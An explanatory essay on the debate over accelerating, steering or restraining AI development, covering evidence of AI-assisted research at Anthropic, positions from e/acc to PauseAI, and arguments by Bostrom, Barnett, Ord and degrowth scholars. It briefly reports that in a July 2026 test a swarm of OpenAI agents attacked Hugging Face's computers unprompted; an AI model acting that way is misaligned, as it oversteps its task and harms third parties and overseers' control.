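# Accelerating, steering or restraining AI development: the arguments and the evidence

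## What it means to accelerate, steer or restrain AI

The debate over the pace of AI development is about whether companies and governments should build more capable AI as fast as possible, change what kinds of it they build, or deliberately hold some of it back. Acceleration means making AI capabilities advance faster than they otherwise would, or removing what slows them. Steering means changing which technologies people build, in what order and under what conditions, whatever the overall speed. Restraint means deliberately not advancing a capability as fast as one could. Its forms, from weakest to strongest, are pacing, which limits the rate of improvement without stopping it; a pause, which stops the development of more capable models for a time; and a ban, which forbids it.

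### The basic terms

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that programmers write. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. Training and running these models takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Many proposals for controlling AI start with chips because compute is physical and expensive.

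A capability is something a model can do. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One common measure is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that a model can finish by itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, managed at least sixteen hours, close to the longest the test can measure.

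Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. In September 2026, President Trump ordered the US government to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "AI", as Zachary Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), so a US government document about "super intelligence" may now refer to any kind of AI.

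An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny could count, but a terrible war would not if people recovered from it. Critics of the AI industry worry about such a catastrophe, and according to Basu, the AI company Anthropic also warns investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

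Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Writers disagree about how much of the work the models must do before the term applies. The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November 2026 reserves the term for a process that needs no human intervention, and uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research to models. Anthropic was using the strict meaning when it wrote "We are not there yet" in June 2026. Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. The two statements are consistent because Amodei was using the wider meaning.

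### How far AI already builds AI

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models have gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. Models also run experiments. In one project, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly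 to full-size models. According to AISI, people still generally set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

It is harder to say how much faster AI improves as a result. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks both numbers overstate the real gain.

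METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, reached a still lower estimate after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and that faster growth in compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

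Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. The best available estimate is a doubling, for one company and for tasks with clear answers.

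### Speed, direction and understanding

Arguments about AI often run together how fast capabilities advance, in which direction they advance, and how well people understand what they are building.

Developers can change the speed of AI development without changing its direction, and vice versa. Suppose a company has a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It can give the model first to the people who maintain important software, or sell it to everybody on the same day. Whichever it chooses, it can start training a more powerful successor tomorrow or in a year. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations Mythos Preview so that they could secure their systems. The model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, and Anthropic reports that the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to patching them. Early access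 and extra time each help the people doing the patching, even without the other.

Regulators, as well as companies, choose a direction for AI. The communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others, and that without them a new technology "bends toward money".

Understanding here means being able to predict, explain and check what a model will do. It can lag behind capability even when a developer has chosen a sensible direction. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. AISI warns that faster research could get ahead of the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards. But slowing down does not produce understanding by itself. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023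 would have taught researchers little, because models then were too weak to misbehave in instructive ways.

### The range of positions

People who favor accelerating AI want its benefits sooner and want their own country to stay ahead. President Trump is the most powerful of them. His administration released the *2025 AI Action Plan* in July 2025. According to AGORA's summary, the plan promotes AI by removing regulations and by tying funding to how favorable a state's rules are to AI, but it also prioritizes evaluations and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

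Others want to steer AI without slowing it, because they think safety work and fast progress support each other. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters and officials at the White House in September 2026 that "Trust and innovation are not in conflict". He was there for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Basu describes it, the accord has six companies accept outside evaluators and independent board oversight while they keep developing AI.

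Amodei is the best-known advocate of pacing AI development so that work on risks has time to keep up. In his September essay, he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training"; companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, is more cautious. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

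The campaign group PauseAI wants a worldwide pause in training the most powerful general models until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate in which people worried about AI risk could not agree on what "pause" meant. Some meant a halt just before AI becomes dangerous, others meant a halt until a regulator was ready, and a few wanted a total stop.

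A ban forbids a kind of system outright, because its supporters think no developer could control it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, began collecting signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even this prohibition could end once there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe, and strong public support. So in practice a ban can differ from a conditional pause mainly in what it covers and how hard it is to lift.

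These positions leave open who should decide. Karpf shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race to the bottom but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

The word "steering" is also ambiguous, because people who favour it can disagree about whether to slow down. For Huang, it means adding audits and carrying on instead of slowing down. Supporters of differential technological development want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, so for them steering includes delaying the dangerous ones. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) treats steering and slowing as separate and asks for both. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", yet wants developers to "not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down enough".

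### Chronology

- 2000: founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
- 2002 and 2003: the philosopher Nick Bostrom's papers "Existential Risks" and "Astronomical Waste"
- 2012: victory of the neural network AlexNet in the ImageNet image-recognition contest
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*
- 2015: founding of OpenAI
- 2017: the Asilomar AI Principles; the transformer, the design behind current frontier models
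- 2020: GPT-3
- 2021: founding of Anthropic
- November 2022: ChatGPT
- March 2023: GPT-4; open letter for a six-month pause
- November 2023: AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park
- August 2024: entry into force of the EU's AI Act
- January 2025: Trump's executive order on removing barriers to American AI leadership
- July 2025: US AI Action Plan
- October 2025: statement for a prohibition on superintelligence
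- April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing
- July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*; the attack on Hugging Face
- September 2026: Amodei's first pacing essay; White House Accord on Super Intelligence
- November 2026: METR's assessment of Anthropic; Amodei's principles for legislation

### Which evidence bears on the question

How much evidence can help depends on whether people disagree about predictions or values. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, thought afterwards that the vast majority of the differences were about predictions, not values. In his account, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, optimists about making AI safe opposed a pause, while most pessimists seemed open to evidence that a specific system was safe. Amodei's change of mind fits that view, since he attributes it to the faster progress of 2026 and the Hugging Face attack.

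Some of the disagreement is about values. Someone who counts only the interests of people now alive may accept different risks from someone who also counts everyone who might live later. Philosophical argument can show what follows from each view, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Economic models calculate how much delay would be justified, but their results depend on the assumed probability of catastrophe and on how much delay is assumed to reduce it.

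Whether delay makes a technology safer depends partly on whether people learn more about it by scaling it up or by letting time pass. Theories of learning can identify the conditions under which each works better, and studies of real models can test whether those conditions hold. In July 2025 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, the resulting report, sets out the assumptions behind the experts' disagreements and the new evidence that could help resolve them. METR's work inside Anthropic is evidence of this kind, but it bears directly on how fast one company is moving now and much less on when the acceleration will end.

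Restraint also has to be workable. Game theory shows when rivals would keep an agreement, given what each stands to gain by breaking it. Simulations let people try out a pause or a speed limit and look for the points at which it fails, though the players risk nothing. Historical cases can prove that societies have held a technology back, but the lessons for AI depend heavily on which case is chosen. In the 2023 debate, one participant took the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that a pause was impossible, while Manheim took arms treaties as a sign that one could work. The record of companies and governments since 2023 is closer to the present case, but it is short. Whether a policy could last depends partly on what researchers, AI company staff and the public expect and would accept. Surveys can establish this, though not whether the respondents are right about the risk.

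## Philosophical arguments for speed and for direction

### The growth of intelligence as a duty

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that grew up on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, and AI above all, to develop as fast as possible with little central control. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and includes many of the people who worry about AI risk. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, a founder of e/acc, posts under the name Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a post in his newsletter, gives the reasoning roughly as follows:

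1. Physical processes favour arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy from their surroundings and turn it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Life, intelligence and market economies all do this, and the smarter and larger they are, the better they do it. The future will therefore tend to contain more of them.
3. Nobody can control a system as complex as a civilisation from the top, and attempts to do so suppress the variety that it needs to adapt.
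4. People should therefore help the process along, following the "will of the universe", and let markets find the uses of each new technology.

The conclusion does not follow from the physics. The first two premises describe what tends to happen, but the conclusion is about what people ought to do. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that an "ought" cannot be derived from facts alone. A reader who replied to the post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body would return nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus to the ecosystem, which is true but does not justify letting her die.

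Supporters sometimes answer that resisting the universe is futile. But if the growth of intelligence is inevitable, nobody needs to accelerate it, and if people can slow it down, they still need a reason not to. The dispute over AI is also largely about speed, which thermodynamics doesn't cover. Thermodynamics describes which way a process can run, while kinetics, a separate field, describes how fast it runs.

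A supporter could supply the missing premise by holding that intelligence is good in itself and that more of it is better. The argument would then be valid, but many people would reject the premise once they saw what it implies. The post expresses no particular loyalty to biological life and predicts that intelligence will move into other materials to reach the stars. Someone who accepts this could welcome a future without humans. The post also claims that there is no need to worry about intelligent machines that feel nothing, because conscious ones would outcompete them, but it offers no evidence for that.

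The claim about central control is the strongest part of the case, and it does not depend on physics. Planners do lack knowledge that is spread across millions of people. The post also cites Fisher's theorem in evolutionary biology, by which a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. But selection works only if some members survive when others fail, so the theorem does not support experiments that risk killing everyone.

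### Lives lost to delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen names Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but Andreessen's own argument is about human welfare. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he thinks lasting growth has to come from technology. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from many causes, including car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that any slowdown will cause deaths, and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

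Even if AI would save many lives, a slowdown could prevent more deaths than it causes, because faster AI might also kill people. A reply in Fortune (2023) raised this objection. To rule out that possibility, Andreessen needs a premise about safety. In the manifesto, he lists among his beliefs that people "will always be the masters of technology", but he gives no argument for it. He lists "existential risk" separately, with the precautionary principle and degrowth, among the ideas he blames for demoralising society.

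Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic. The finding covers only the benefits of innovation. If developers also bear just a small part of the damage when a product goes wrong, the market gives them too little incentive to be careful.

The word "murder" also implies that failing to build a life-saving technology is as bad as killing. Most people distinguish between the two. If Andreessen rejects that distinction to condemn delay, he has to count deaths caused by haste in the same way.

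### Bostrom's case for safety over speed

Much of the later debate about delay goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which begins with a case for speed that looks overwhelming. Bostrom addresses utilitarians, who think that people should produce as much wellbeing as possible. He estimates that 10²³ people could live at once in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, if each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could support 10¹⁰ people. A century lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10¹³ potential century-long lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

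But extinction would prevent all of those lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today can hasten or delay technology by decades at most. Suppose that a settled future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A year's delay would lose one billionth of its value, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one part in a billion. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would save one hundredth of the future's value on average, which is worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety first and speed a distant second.

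The result depends on counting future wellbeing as much as present wellbeing. For someone who discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year merely because it comes later, each year of delay removes about 1% of the future's value. A one-percentage-point cut in risk then justifies a delay of roughly one year instead of ten million. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, but economists often use it.

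The argument also depends on an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for a particular person. Almost any large change in technology alters when people have children and therefore which children they have. The people born after a delay would not have existed without it, so the delay has not made them worse off. In practice, then, a person-affecting view counts mainly the interests of people alive now.

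Bostrom also considers a person-affecting utilitarian, who is concerned with people alive today. If none of them will live to see the stars settled, extinction would cost each about forty years of life. He compares that disaster to world poverty and disease, which are very important but do not override everything else. But some of them might live that long if researchers find a way to stop ageing, and Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to put the chance below 1%. Speed would then matter a great deal, because the treatment has to arrive before they die. A person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe.

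### The interests of people now alive

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, has built a case for accelerating AI on the interests of living people:

1. Nobody can predict how today's AI policy will affect the world over millions of years, so those effects should count for little.
2. An AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would also be powerful enough to transform medicine and make billions of people richer. Delay therefore costs people alive today a great deal.
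3. The chance that AI causes human extinction is very low, and delay would not lower it by much.
4. Developers should therefore build AI faster, with adequate safety measures.

One reply to the first premise is that extinction is permanent, so its distant effects are easier to predict than those of, say, a housing policy. Barnett accepts this for an asteroid that ends all intelligent life. But AIs that killed humanity would outlast it and could settle the galaxy themselves. Eight billion deaths would be terrible, but the vast future in Bostrom's calculation might still happen with different minds in it. Bostrom's definition allows this reading, since it refers to the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the loss of that life's potential, without mentioning humans.

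Barnett's answer works only if an AI civilisation would be almost exactly as valuable, on average, as a human one. If it were worth 1% less, the loss on Bostrom's figures would be equivalent to 10²¹ lives at any one time, far more than the eight billion people alive today. Barnett thinks an AI civilisation could be more or less valuable than a human one, because nobody has good evidence about what such AIs would feel or value. He suspects that people who assume humans would do better are favouring their own species. His critics reply that human minds are the only guide anyone has to what is worth valuing, and that AIs would probably care about other things.

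Barnett would accept a year's delay to AI if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a decade's delay that cut the risk by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die whom AI might have saved. That figure is too high, because about 60 million people die each year, or 600 million in a decade, and AI would not save all of them. Both of his conclusions still hold with the lower figure. One percentage point of risk to eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If AI would otherwise have prevented every death, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by three quarters of a percentage point to save as many expected lives as it lost. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, less than a tenth of a point would be enough.

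Bostrom's impersonal count required a reduction of one part in a billion. The first of these person-affecting estimates requires a reduction more than seven million times as large. Economic models, including one that Bostrom published in 2026, count years of life instead of lives, which would change the figure again.

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still object that AI companies have no right to risk everyone's lives on it without asking them. Barnett is not persuaded, because he judges actions by their results and sees little difference between causing deaths and allowing them. People who do see a difference will demand much better odds before they let a company take the risk.

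### Moving history forward by a year

One can also favour speed without any particular view about AI, because progress has made life better and it would be good to have more of it sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord tests this argument in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) by imagining a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, institutions and morals permanently one year ahead of where they would have been. He measures the effect with the method from *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, which treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of how good life is at each moment.

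To see the result in a simple case, suppose humanity has ten years left, and quality of life is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second, and so on.

| | Quality of life in each year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 55 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 65 |
| One year ahead, end date also a year earlier | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 54 |

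With a fixed end date, people skip a year of quality 1 and gain a year of quality 11. If the end date also comes a year earlier, they lose the skipped year and gain nothing. For any rising curve, the net gain is the value of the extra final year, which exists only if the end date is fixed, minus the value of the year skipped.

Whether faster progress would bring forward the end of humanity depends on what causes that end. If progress were advanced by a year, an asteroid would still strike on the same day, but a weapon that destroyed civilisation soon after its invention would do so a year earlier. Ord does not claim that progress is bad, or that one kind of ending is more likely. He objects that historians and economists who praise progress seldom ask whether it would bring the end forward, although the answer determines whether faster progress is good.

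Ord himself offers advocates of progress a promising reply. If the last years would be ten times as good as the present one, bringing progress forward is beneficial on average as long as the chance of a fixed end date is above 10%. Advocates could also point out that people in the shortened history have nine years with an average quality of 6, rather than ten years with an average of 5.5. Ord averages over the original ten years, so he counts the missing year as zero. Someone who cares only about how good life is for those who live it may prefer the shorter history.

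Some dangers, called state risks, also depend on how long people stay at a given stage. If the world runs a constant risk of catastrophe until some protective technology arrives, getting that technology a year sooner removes a year of risk. Transition risk comes from the advance itself, so hurrying only brings it forward. Where all the danger is state risk, skipping a year is worthwhile if that year's chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the whole future, exceeds the value of the year. If the risk is one in a thousand per year, the future would have to be worth more than a thousand years like the present one to justify skipping a year.

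AI may involve both kinds of risk. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the argument that a safe superintelligence could protect people from engineered viruses and other new technologies, and that waiting for it is therefore dangerous too. This would favour moving quickly but carefully, though he notes that researchers still dispute the argument.

### Changing the order of arrival

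Ord suggests that people who cannot show that faster progress is good should try to change where humanity is going, not only how soon it gets there. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a similar distinction by comparing the world to a ship. Rowing moves the ship faster on its present course, while steering means looking ahead and choosing a better one. More rowing is welcome if the ship is heading somewhere good, but it does not help anyone find out whether it is.

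One way of steering is differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into advice that governments and research funders delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and give preference to those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include safety technologies, which change the dangerous thing itself, as carbon capture does to a coal plant; defensive technologies, which protect people from it, as vaccines do with viruses; and substitutes, such as solar power, which provide the same benefit with less danger.

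The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if every feasible technology will arrive eventually. Sandberg points out that there was no strong reason for long sea voyages to come before vaccines. Had vaccines come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. Safeguards added late can also work poorly. In the 1960s the United States began adding electronic locks to its nuclear weapons, but the armed forces resented them and may have set the codes to all zeros.

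Governments have some power over the order in which technologies are developed. Sandbrink and colleagues use low-emission energy as their model. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, or by almost 90% after ten doublings, so early support that looked wasteful made the panels cheap later. He thinks the Manhattan and Apollo projects, the usual examples of speeding up a technology, are poor models because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

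Ord points out that if advancing all progress together would be bad, while advancing some parts of it would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. There might therefore be reason to delay some science and technology as well as to speed up moral and institutional progress. Sandberg prefers to stress acceleration, partly because researchers welcome new money and fight cuts.

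Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a political programme in 2023. He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology usually does great harm, but he makes an exception for superintelligent AI, which could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control if people build it in the wrong way. *d/acc* (2025) restates the programme as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding technology up while favouring what helps people defend themselves over what helps them do harm. Other versions of the idea lack the "decentralized and democratic" condition. A worldwide surveillance system might protect people from terrorists with bioweapons, but it would also concentrate power, which Buterin wants to avoid.

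Defence may not always keep up with attack. Destroying a building is easier than protecting it, and a small lead in intelligence could turn into a large lead in weapons. Buterin is encouraged that people dealt with smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer after the damage had begun. Those successes give little reassurance about a danger that might not leave time for a second attempt.

### Telling protective from dangerous technology

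All of this assumes that people can tell in advance which technologies will protect and which will endanger, but inventors and governments have often been wrong. When asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design stealth bombers. A remedy can also depend on the technology that causes the harm, so holding back that technology holds back the remedy.

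Sandberg, who gives the examples of Maxim and Ufimtsev, replies that prediction is often, but not always, unreliable. Anyone can see that solar power is broadly good and that a new, long-lived poison is broadly bad. Prediction is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists knew that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a chemical one before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves by small steps or spreads slowly. For example, cryptographers know that a powerful quantum computer could break most current encryption, and they are already replacing it. Sandbrink and colleagues similarly conclude that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable".

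These replies are weaker for AI. Sandberg himself says that the approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to foresee and often mixed. But he also calls AI a very clear case for it, because methods for making AI safe ought to arrive before powerful AI does. Both statements can be true only if safety methods can be separated from capabilities, which is sometimes difficult. Training a model to do what its users intend makes it both safer and more useful. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

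A more ambitious proposal is to speed up specialised AI for medicine and slow down general models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to offer the benefits without the danger. Barnett doubts that such tools would achieve much on their own. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also depended on other industries, such as large-scale liquid helium production. He expects AI to speed up medicine mainly through general-purpose agents, whose usefulness is also what makes them dangerous. If he is right, steering can prevent less of the harm from slowing down than its supporters hope.

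Holding back a dangerous technology requires nearly everyone to judge it correctly, whereas speeding up a protective one can succeed even when most people are mistaken. Suppose twenty laboratories could each build something harmful, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg observes that it becomes a blessing for protective projects. If twenty funders each have a 5% chance of recognising a valuable vaccine, the chance that at least one funds it is also about 64%. But a dangerous project that looks protective also needs only one funder.

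### How large the risk is and whether delay lowers it

Barnett admits that his case depends heavily on the risk of extinction being low. Ethical theory can't establish how high that risk is. He considers acceleration the more sensible choice for people alive today if the chance of extinction is below about 15%, and agrees that delay would be rational if it were very high.

Ethical arguments also can't establish how far a delay would reduce the risk. Bostrom and Barnett would both accept a year's delay that lowered it by ten percentage points, and neither way of counting lives would justify a delay that didn't lower it at all. The choice between the two ways of counting matters when the reduction is between one part in a billion and a fraction of a percentage point.

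The impersonal view is hard to apply at the lower end of that range. By Bostrom's reckoning, a delay is worth accepting if it reduces the risk by more than one part in a billion. But a delay could also increase the risk, for example by letting a less careful rival take the lead, and an increase of one part in a billion would be reason enough to reject it. Nobody can measure effects that small, or even tell whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk. Bostrom's argument makes safety the priority, but it favours restraint only if there is separate evidence that restraint makes AI safer.

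People who want a delay expect safety research to catch up if it has more time. Barnett instead expects a delay mostly to interrupt learning, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use, as people saw what went wrong and fixed it. His examples are good evidence about failures that leave most people alive to learn from them, but much weaker evidence about a failure that nobody survives.

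## Whether rejecting degrowth also rules out restraint

Degrowth and restraint in AI would both require people to give up economic gains to avoid a danger. Many people think degrowth will never happen because societies don't turn down wealth. If they are right, a pause in AI may look just as unlikely, but whether it is depends on what each proposal would take away, from whom and for how long.

### What degrowth scholars propose

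In *A response to the Financial Times*, the economist Timothée Parrique defines degrowth as a democratically planned and fair reduction of production and consumption that lightens ecological footprints and protects wellbeing. A reduction must meet all of these conditions to count as degrowth. He says that calling an undemocratic contraction degrowth would be like calling a cold-blooded animal a mammal.

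For the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis, the aim of degrowth is to reduce throughput, the energy and materials that an economy takes in and later throws away. A fall in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, is a likely result. Modellers disagree about how large the fall would be. The estimates Parrique collects include 1–2% a year for EU countries, 5.3% a year for Australia and a 50% contraction in France by 2050.

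Degrowth therefore goes further than slower growth, since an economy that grows by 1% instead of 2% is still getting bigger. Degrowth also differs from a recession, which nobody plans and which puts people out of work. Parrique says that equating them because GDP falls in both is like confusing an amputation with a diet because both reduce weight. Degrowth scholars would share out the remaining work through a shorter working week and guarantee a job to anyone who wanted one.

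Most degrowth scholars are not hostile to technology. Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist, writes in Truthdig's *On Technology and Degrowth* that rich countries need better batteries, heat pumps and trains, and that governments should fund such innovations directly instead of growing the whole economy and hoping they appear. He would reduce production of sport utility vehicles, private jets and fast fashion, and move engineers from advertising algorithms to renewable energy. The Green European Journal describes a precedent from the 1970s, when workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer about to cut thousands of jobs, drew up a plan to make wind turbines, hybrid cars and medical devices instead. The management and the government both rejected the plan, which shows that proposing another direction for technology is easier than getting the owners to adopt it.

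Serge Latouche, one of the degrowth movement's best-known figures, called in 2009 for a moratorium on technoscientific innovation, according to the writer Max Wilbert. A follower of Latouche would halt AI along with much else, while a follower of Hickel might want more of some kinds of AI. Supporting growth doesn't determine a person's view on restraint either. Amodei wants AI's economic benefits and also wants to pace its development.

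### Why critics call it unrealistic

Critics doubt that voters would accept degrowth. In the video that Parrique answers, the *Financial Times* columnist Soumaya Keynes asks how rich countries could have less growth without nasty political consequences, since people dislike recessions and stagnant living standards. Parrique replies that people overestimate what growth does for them. The United Kingdom comes 23rd in the World Happiness Report, well behind Costa Rica (6th) and Mexico (10th), which have much lower GDP per person. These rankings are good evidence that people in a poorer country can be content, but weak evidence that people in a rich country would be content to become poorer.

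Voters would also have to trust the government to share a smaller total fairly. Parrique cites an estimate that 58% of French household income would cover every household's minimum needs, so in theory France could lose 42% of its income without creating poverty. But the closer it came to that limit, the more equally people would have to share what was left, and they would surely fight over how to divide it.

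Degrowth would also need many countries to take part. Each country bears the losses from its own contraction, while the world shares the ecological benefit, so each has a reason to let others contract instead. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil were among the six largest emitters of greenhouse gases in 2023. Parrique points out that Europe and North America have produced half of all emissions since 1850. This is a reason for them to contract first, but it doesn't reduce what other countries emit now.

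Degrowth scholars agree that poor countries need to grow, and would ask only rich countries to shrink their economies. Hickel cites models in which ten billion people have decent living standards while the world uses less energy, given advanced technology and far greater equality. The models show that this is physically possible, but they provide little evidence about how a poor country that sells goods to rich ones would get by while its customers cut back.

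Many economists add that degrowth is unnecessary, because dozens of countries have cut carbon emissions while their economies grew. Parrique answers that carbon is only one of several ecological pressures. This dispute is about whether degrowth is needed and has no bearing on whether people would accept it.

### From degrowth to AI

The argument that carries the verdict over to AI runs roughly as follows:

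1. Degrowth asks people to give up economic gains to avoid a disaster that many of them doubt.
2. People will not agree, because voters resist losses, countries don't trust one another to join in, and the poor need the gains.
3. Restraint in AI asks people for the same sacrifice.
4. People will therefore not agree to restraint in AI either.

In 2024, effective altruists debated this parallel online. The person who raised it found the arguments that an AI pause is impossible very similar to the arguments that degrowth is impossible, and concluded that people who don't accept that a pause is impossible should be slower to call degrowth impossible. Another participant replied that arguments can have the same form without having equally true premises. One can consistently think that an AI pause is feasible and degrowth isn't, or the reverse.

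The reply is logically correct, but the original complaint still has some force, because calling something impossible without examining the premises is an equally weak argument in both debates.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, objected that leading writers in their field treat stopping a technology as unworkable or undesirable, recommend differential technological development instead, and seldom investigate whether stopping could work. Some readers took them to be advocating degrowth, but a society can stop one technology without shrinking its economy. Many jurisdictions, for example, forbid their own agencies to use facial recognition in order to protect civil liberties. The example has limits, since a government controls its own agencies far more easily than it controls private AI companies, let alone foreign ones. Cremer and Kemp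 are right that claims about feasibility need evidence, and historical cases of restraint provide some.

Everything now depends on the third premise. It is true of some kinds of restraint and false of others.

### Delayed growth and shrinking output

In an illustration with invented growth rates, an economy grows by 2% a year, and AI would raise that to 5%. The government can let the faster growth start now or delay it. The table compares these choices with an economy that shrinks by 2% a year, which is at the upper end of the estimates for EU countries.

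| Path | Output after ten years (today = 100) |
|---|---|
| 5% growth from the start | 163 |
| 2% for one year, then 5% | 158 |
| 2% for five years, then 5% | 141 |
| 2% throughout | 122 |
| Shrinking 2% a year | 82 |

A one-year delay leaves output about 2.9% lower than it would have been, because the economy grows by 2% instead of 5% for one year (1.02 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 0.971). The delayed economy is still 58% larger than today. The shrinking economy is 18% smaller than today and half the size of the one that adopted AI immediately.

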